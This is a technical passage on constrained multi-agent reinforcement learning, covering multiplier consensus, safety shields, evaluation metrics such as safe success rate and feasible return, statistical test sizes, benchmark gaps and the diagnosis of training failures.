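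Convergence proofs for team methods often establish less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues point out that several earlier results show only that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes. For the lifting robots, the unstable balance point and never lifting are both stationary points. Yang and colleagues' method, DeCOM, splits each policy into a base part and a perturbation, and its convergence result covers only the perturbation, with the base held fixed.

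### One policy for every multiplier

The designer can train a policy that works at any value of the multiplier, rather than wait for the multiplier to settle. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026), each agent's policy takes the multiplier as an input alongside its local state. The agents train separately over a range of multipliers. At run time, the multiplier continues to change with the measured cost, and the agents adjust their behaviour to it without further learning.

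The agents agree on the multiplier by averaging with their neighbours. Suppose three agents stand in a line with multipliers of 2, 5 and 8, and each moves a third of the way towards each neighbour's value. After one round they hold 3, 5 and 7, and after two rounds about 3.7, 5 and 6.3. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that both the disagreement and the constraint violation stay bounded if the network is sufficiently connected. Better connections and more rounds of averaging tighten the bound on violation.

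The method assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's state and that the team's reward and cost are sums of individual rewards and costs. These assumptions also remove the duality gap, because agents that do not interact lose nothing by randomising independently. They suit buildings that share a power supply, but not robots that lift a load together.

In simulations of such a power grid, agents without the averaging step stayed within its capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely. With averaging, the same policies satisfied both the capacity limit and the demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a centralised solution's. The method scaled to 1,000 agents. The limit applies to a long-run average, so brief overloads are still possible.

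Although the proof does not cover the lifting robots, the idea shows how a swinging multiplier can be useful. If both robots lift whenever a common multiplier is below 10, the multiplier moves between 9.75 and 10.25 at run time and serves as a shared signal to lift on every second attempt. But if each robot has its own copy, and A's is 9.9 while B's is 10.1, A lifts alone.

### Correcting actions instead of rewards

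A designer can also leave the reward alone and correct the agents' actions. A safety layer, or shield, checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. One common type uses a control barrier function $b(s)$, which is non-negative in safe states. The layer chooses the closest action to the proposed one that satisfies

$$b(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,b(s_t),$$

where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. With $\kappa=0.2$, a robot that has a margin of 1 metre must keep at least 0.8 metres after the next step. A valid shield can keep the team safe during training as well as afterwards. Zhang and colleagues warn that building one takes expertise, especially for teams, and that corrections can make agents uncooperative or leave them deadlocked. A shield against lone lifts would also need to know both robots' choices before either moves.

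The critic then has to learn from what the robots actually did. Suppose A proposes to lift, B proposes to wait, and the shield makes A wait. The reward and cost come from both robots waiting. There are two consistent ways to train on this:

- The designer can treat the shield as part of the environment. The critic and the actor update both use the proposed action, and the critic learns that proposing a lone lift is harmless while the shield is present.
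- The critic can take the executed action as input. The algorithm must then pass the actors' proposals through the shield whenever it asks the critic for their value, including the next actions in the critic's training target. The critic never sees a lone lift, so its estimate for one is only a guess.

Reinforcing the executed action as if A had chosen it is a mistake, because A's probability of waiting is not the probability that the shielded team waits. If the shield prevents every violation, the measured cost is zero, the multiplier falls to zero and the actors have no incentive to act safely without the shield. Penalising them for each correction restores that incentive, but it also penalises failed attempts a second time, so it can teach the robots to stop lifting.

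## Testing whether the trained team is safe and useful

The designer needs measures that combine safety with usefulness, because a team can have a perfect safety record by never attempting its task, or earn the most reward by ignoring its limits.

### Counting safe successes

Average reward and average cost do not show whether the successful episodes were also the safe ones. Suppose two teams each run 100 test episodes, and each team succeeds in 80 and violates a safety constraint in 20. If each success earns a reward of 1 and each episode with a violation incurs a cost of 1, both teams have an average reward of 0.8 and an average cost of 0.2. But if the first team's violations all occur in failed episodes, 80 of its episodes are both safe and successful. If the second team's violations all occur in successful episodes, only 60 are.

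| Outcome | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal, no violation | 40 | 50 |
| Reached the goal, with a violation | 40 | 10 |
| Missed the goal, no violation | 20 | 0 |
| Missed the goal, with a violation | 0 | 40 |

X reaches the goal in more episodes than Y (80 against 60) and avoids violations in more episodes (60 against 50). But Y has the higher safe success rate, 50% against 40% for X, because this rate counts only the episodes in the first row, where the team reaches the goal without a violation.

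If a share $G$ of episodes reach the goal and a share $S$ have no violation, the safe success rate can lie anywhere between $\max(0,\,G+S-1)$ and $\min(G,S)$. For X, that is between 40% and 60%.

In the one-obstacle transport task of Zheng and colleagues, the team trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian reached the goal in about a third of episodes and avoided violations in about a third. It did both in only 7% of episodes, compared with about 11% if the two outcomes were independent. The team was therefore less likely to deliver the load in episodes without violations than in episodes with them.

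*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing a policy without access to its internals, uses a similar measure. An episode fails if it misses the goal or if its total cost exceeds a budget, so this version tolerates a little cost. GS, Ravi and colleagues warn that a policy can look safe by ending episodes early, since a short episode leaves less time for violations. Counting a missed goal as a failure prevents this.

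### Feasible return and its cliff

Some tasks, such as running as fast as a speed limit allows, have no finish line. For these, Patel and Truong use feasible return, which counts a policy's return only if its average cost is within the budget:

$$J_F(\pi)=\begin{cases}J_R(\pi)&\text{if }J_C(\pi)\le d,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table shows their results for a half-cheetah controlled by two agents, with a budget of 25. The last column is for the best checkpoint within the budget.

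| Method | Final return | Final cost | Best feasible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 3,068 | 667 | 1,094 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,882 | 1.1 | 1,904 |

MAPPO has a higher final return but a lower feasible return. Its feasible return presumably comes from an early checkpoint, before the robot had learned to run fast.

Feasible return drops to zero as soon as a team's cost exceeds the budget. With a budget of 20, a team with a return of 1,000 scores 1,000 if its cost is 20 and zero if its cost is 20.1. Measurement noise can easily produce a difference that small. When six agents controlled the half-cheetah, MACPO finished with an average cost of 25.29 against a budget of 25, with a standard deviation of 2.43 between runs. Because that average is over budget, its final return of 1,159 would count as zero. Designers should therefore report return and cost alongside feasible return.

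When returns can be negative, a reckless team with a score of zero outranks a safe team with a return of −16. Marking the reckless team as infeasible, with no score, avoids this.

Picking the best checkpoint also favours lucky measurements. CA-MAMBA, the method proposed in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trains a team mostly inside a learned simulator. On a half-cheetah task with a cost limit of 25, its average cost was 38 after 800,000 steps, 4 after 900,000 and 17 after a million. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses one checkpoint per training run using ten episodes at a time, then tests it separately on 1,000 episodes.

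### Violations during training and afterwards

Violations by the finished team always matter, and violations during training also matter if the team learns on real machines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises keeping training curves separate from final test results, since they measure different things.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) tests single robots. It counts every fall throughout training, then freezes the final policy and tests it without the recovery controller that stepped in during training. When it counts the falls needed to reach a given success level, it records runs that never reach that level as unsolved, because dropping them would make an unreliable method look better.

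A team can do well on final cost but badly on the cost it accumulates above the limit during training, or the reverse. After a million steps on a two-agent ant, CA-MAMBA's average cost was within the limit, but it had accumulated more cost above the limit than MACPO. Patel and Truong's violation rates seem to combine violations during training with those of the final policy. MAPPO ended with a cost of 667 on the half-cheetah, far above the budget of 25, yet its reported violation rate was only 71%. That would make sense if the rate includes early policies that moved too slowly to exceed the budget.

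Tests of the finished team should also match how it will run:

- **Choice of actions.** Training draws actions at random from each policy, but many tests use only the most likely action. Two robots that each lift with probability 0.6 tip the load in 48% of training attempts. In a test that uses the most likely action, they always lift together and have zero cost. The test result is valid only if the robots will also act that way in use.
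- **Information.** CA-MAMBA's agents normally exchange messages. When they had to act without them on the half-cheetah, average reward fell from 2,527 to 982 and cost rose from 17 to 64, well over the limit. The three runs without messages varied widely, and two ant tasks showed no consistent effect on cost, so the only way to know is to test.

### What an average hides

Suppose one team has a cost of 10 in every episode, while another has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 200 in the rest. Both average 10, so both meet a budget of 25. The average over the worst 5% of episodes, a form of CVaR, is 10 for the first team and 200 for the second.

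*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports not only averages but also the share of episodes with no violation, the largest violation in any episode, and the safety rate of the worst training run.

Averaging the cost over agents can also hide problems. Patel and Truong follow this common convention. If four agents have costs of 80, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 20, which meets a budget of 25 even though one agent far exceeds it. Designers should log each agent's cost separately whenever the environment allows it.

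### How many episodes a test needs

A test with no violations does not prove that violations never happen. If a team violates its limit in 1% of episodes, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent test episodes will contain no violations.

To find what a clean test does establish, let $p$ be the true violation rate. The chance of $N$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the largest rate that the test has not ruled out at confidence $1-\delta$:

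$$p_{\max}=1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

With 300 clean episodes and 95% confidence, $p_{\max}$ is about 1%. A handy approximation at this confidence is $3/N$.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a violation are enough to rule out a violation rate of 5%. If the test does find violations, GS and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which generalises the zero-violation formula. At 95% confidence, one violation in 300 episodes raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. They accept a policy only if this upper limit, not the observed rate, is below the rate the user can tolerate.

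The calculation requires independent episodes, so GS and colleagues start each one from a new random state with new noise. Because the steps within an episode are not independent, 300 steps of one episode cannot replace 300 episodes.

Estimating an average cost reliably also takes many episodes. Suppose an episode's cost can be anything from 0 to 100, and 300 episodes average 20. Hoeffding's inequality, which GS and colleagues use for averages, then guarantees only that the true average is below about 27 at 95% confidence. This bound is cautious because it ignores how much the costs actually vary, but it shows that when the measured average is just under a budget, the true average may still be over it.

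### How many training runs

Running more test episodes gives a better estimate of how one trained team behaves, but it can't show what the next training run would produce. If a method collapses into inaction in one training run out of five, the chance of seeing no collapse is 51% with three runs and 11% with ten. Even if all ten runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

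*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how confidence intervals narrow as runs are added on single-agent safety tasks. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, so the study used ten, with 128 test episodes for each final policy. Multi-agent studies often use fewer runs, and most of the CA-MAMBA experiments used three. In the transport task, Zheng and colleagues tested each of their six runs from the same 500 starting positions. Sharing starting positions makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the 3,000 episodes cover only 500 situations.

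### What the benchmarks leave out

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite in 2021, when no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning existed. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a larger collection of single-agent and multi-agent tasks and SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

Their multi-agent results show why meeting the limit is not enough. On six of the seven speed-limited tasks they list, MAPPO-Lagrangian used at most 2% of its cost budget and earned between 28% and 60% of unconstrained MAPPO's reward. It was safe, but it could probably have earned more reward within the budget. MACPO exceeded the limit on four of the seven tasks.

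These benchmarks mainly lack constraints that apply to a whole team of separate agents. Safety-Gymnasium formally defines each cost as a function of the state and one agent's own action. Its speed-limited tasks assign every agent the same cost, but the agents are parts of one body, so they cannot collide with each other or drop a shared load. Because the cost is the same for every agent, a tester also cannot tell whether one agent is using up the budget. In another set of tasks, two robot hands must cooperate to throw and catch a ball, but the safety limit applies only to the joints of a forefinger.

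Tomilin and colleagues list two popular general multi-agent suites, JaxMARL and VMAS, as having no safety component. Researchers who study team constraints therefore tend to build their own tasks, as Zheng and colleagues did for transport, navigation and traffic.

The CA-MAMBA experiments added two costs to StarCraft combat. One counts the team's lost units and, if enemies are still alive at the end, usually its surviving units too, so a team that hides from the battle gets the same cost as one that loses every unit. The other counts pairs of moving teammates that come too close together, and it does not penalise inaction. On one map, MACPO had zero cost under this second measure and won no battles, while CA-MAMBA had a cost of 0.02 and won 97%. A test designer can use the first approach so that inaction raises the cost.

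Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out safety in human-AI collaboration, and that results in simulation may not transfer to real machines.

### Safety under disturbance

Real sensors and motors are noisy, so GS and colleagues repeat their tests over a grid of noise levels, adding noise to both the policy's observations and the effects of its actions. The policy is fit for use at the noise levels where it still passes.

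Testing a team with random noise may miss serious weaknesses. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, posted in October 2026, tested four safe multi-agent algorithms while disturbing the observations of a few agents. Targeted disturbances, chosen to cause harm, raised safety costs for all four, while task reward stayed close to normal or rose. In a task with six agents, random noise left MAPPO-Lagrangian's safety cost at zero, but targeted disturbances within the same size limit raised its average cost to as much as 21.

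These results are a worst case because they assume an attacker who knows the team's networks. They still show that a team can have low cost under normal conditions and a narrow safety margin, and that monitoring task reward alone would not reveal the problem. The study suggests comparing predicted cost with observed cost while the team is running.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a team misses its cost limit, the cause may be the cost estimates or the multiplier. Training with several fixed penalty weights can separate these causes. The CA-MAMBA experiments did this on an eight-against-eight StarCraft battle with a cost limit of zero. The method scales reward and cost advantages to the same spread, so a weight of 1 gives them equal influence.

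| Penalty weight | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Adjusted, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

A weight of 1 cut the cost by two-thirds, so the cost estimates were good enough to learn from. On a half-cheetah with a limit of 5, the adjusted multiplier rose too slowly and the cost ended at 18, while all six runs with a weight of 1 met the limit and earned about the same reward.

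With a penalty weight of 5, the StarCraft team avoided combat and incurred the maximum cost. A PID controller with settings chosen for another task led to the same result. Its multiplier passed 8 within 600 steps, but the cost stayed at 8, and raising the penalty further would not have helped.

A multiplier can also rise without effect if the cost critic cannot distinguish the unsafe action from safe ones. The actors then get no signal about which action to change, however large the penalty becomes.

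The table lists tests for these and other common failures.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost with low reward | The team has learned to avoid the task, or has not yet learned to do it | Plot the number of attempts. A fall points to avoidance. If attempts were never common, train a copy without the penalty to see whether it can learn the task at all. |
| Rising multiplier with unchanged cost | No policy can meet the budget, the penalty stopped the team from learning, or the cost critic misses the unsafe action | Train on measured cost alone, without the critic. If cost stays above the budget, suspect the budget. If it falls below, try a smaller fixed weight, then check the critic's predictions for unsafe actions. |
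| Cost above budget with a small, slowly rising multiplier | The multiplier's step size is too small | Train with a larger fixed weight. If cost falls and reward holds, speed up the multiplier. |
| Swinging cost | The actors and multiplier overshoot, or the team needs a shared random signal | Add mild damping. If the swings continue, run saved policies in a coordinated mixture. If the mixture meets the budget and earns much more than the best single policy, the team needs the signal. |
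| One agent using up the budget | That agent's policy is careless, or its position in the task is more dangerous | Swap the agents' positions. If the high cost follows the agent, its policy is at fault. If it stays with the position, the task needs unequal shares of the budget. |
| Growing critic error after multiplier updates | A single critic is predicting the penalised reward | Freeze the actors and change only the multiplier. If the error jumps, use separate reward and cost critics. |
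| Low average cost with rare severe episodes | The constraint limits only the average | Measure the worst 5% of episodes in a large new test, then retrain with a limit on severity if necessary. |
| Safe in tests but unsafe in use | The test gave the agents information or protection that they lack in use | Repeat the test with the observations, messages, action selection and shield that the team will actually have. |
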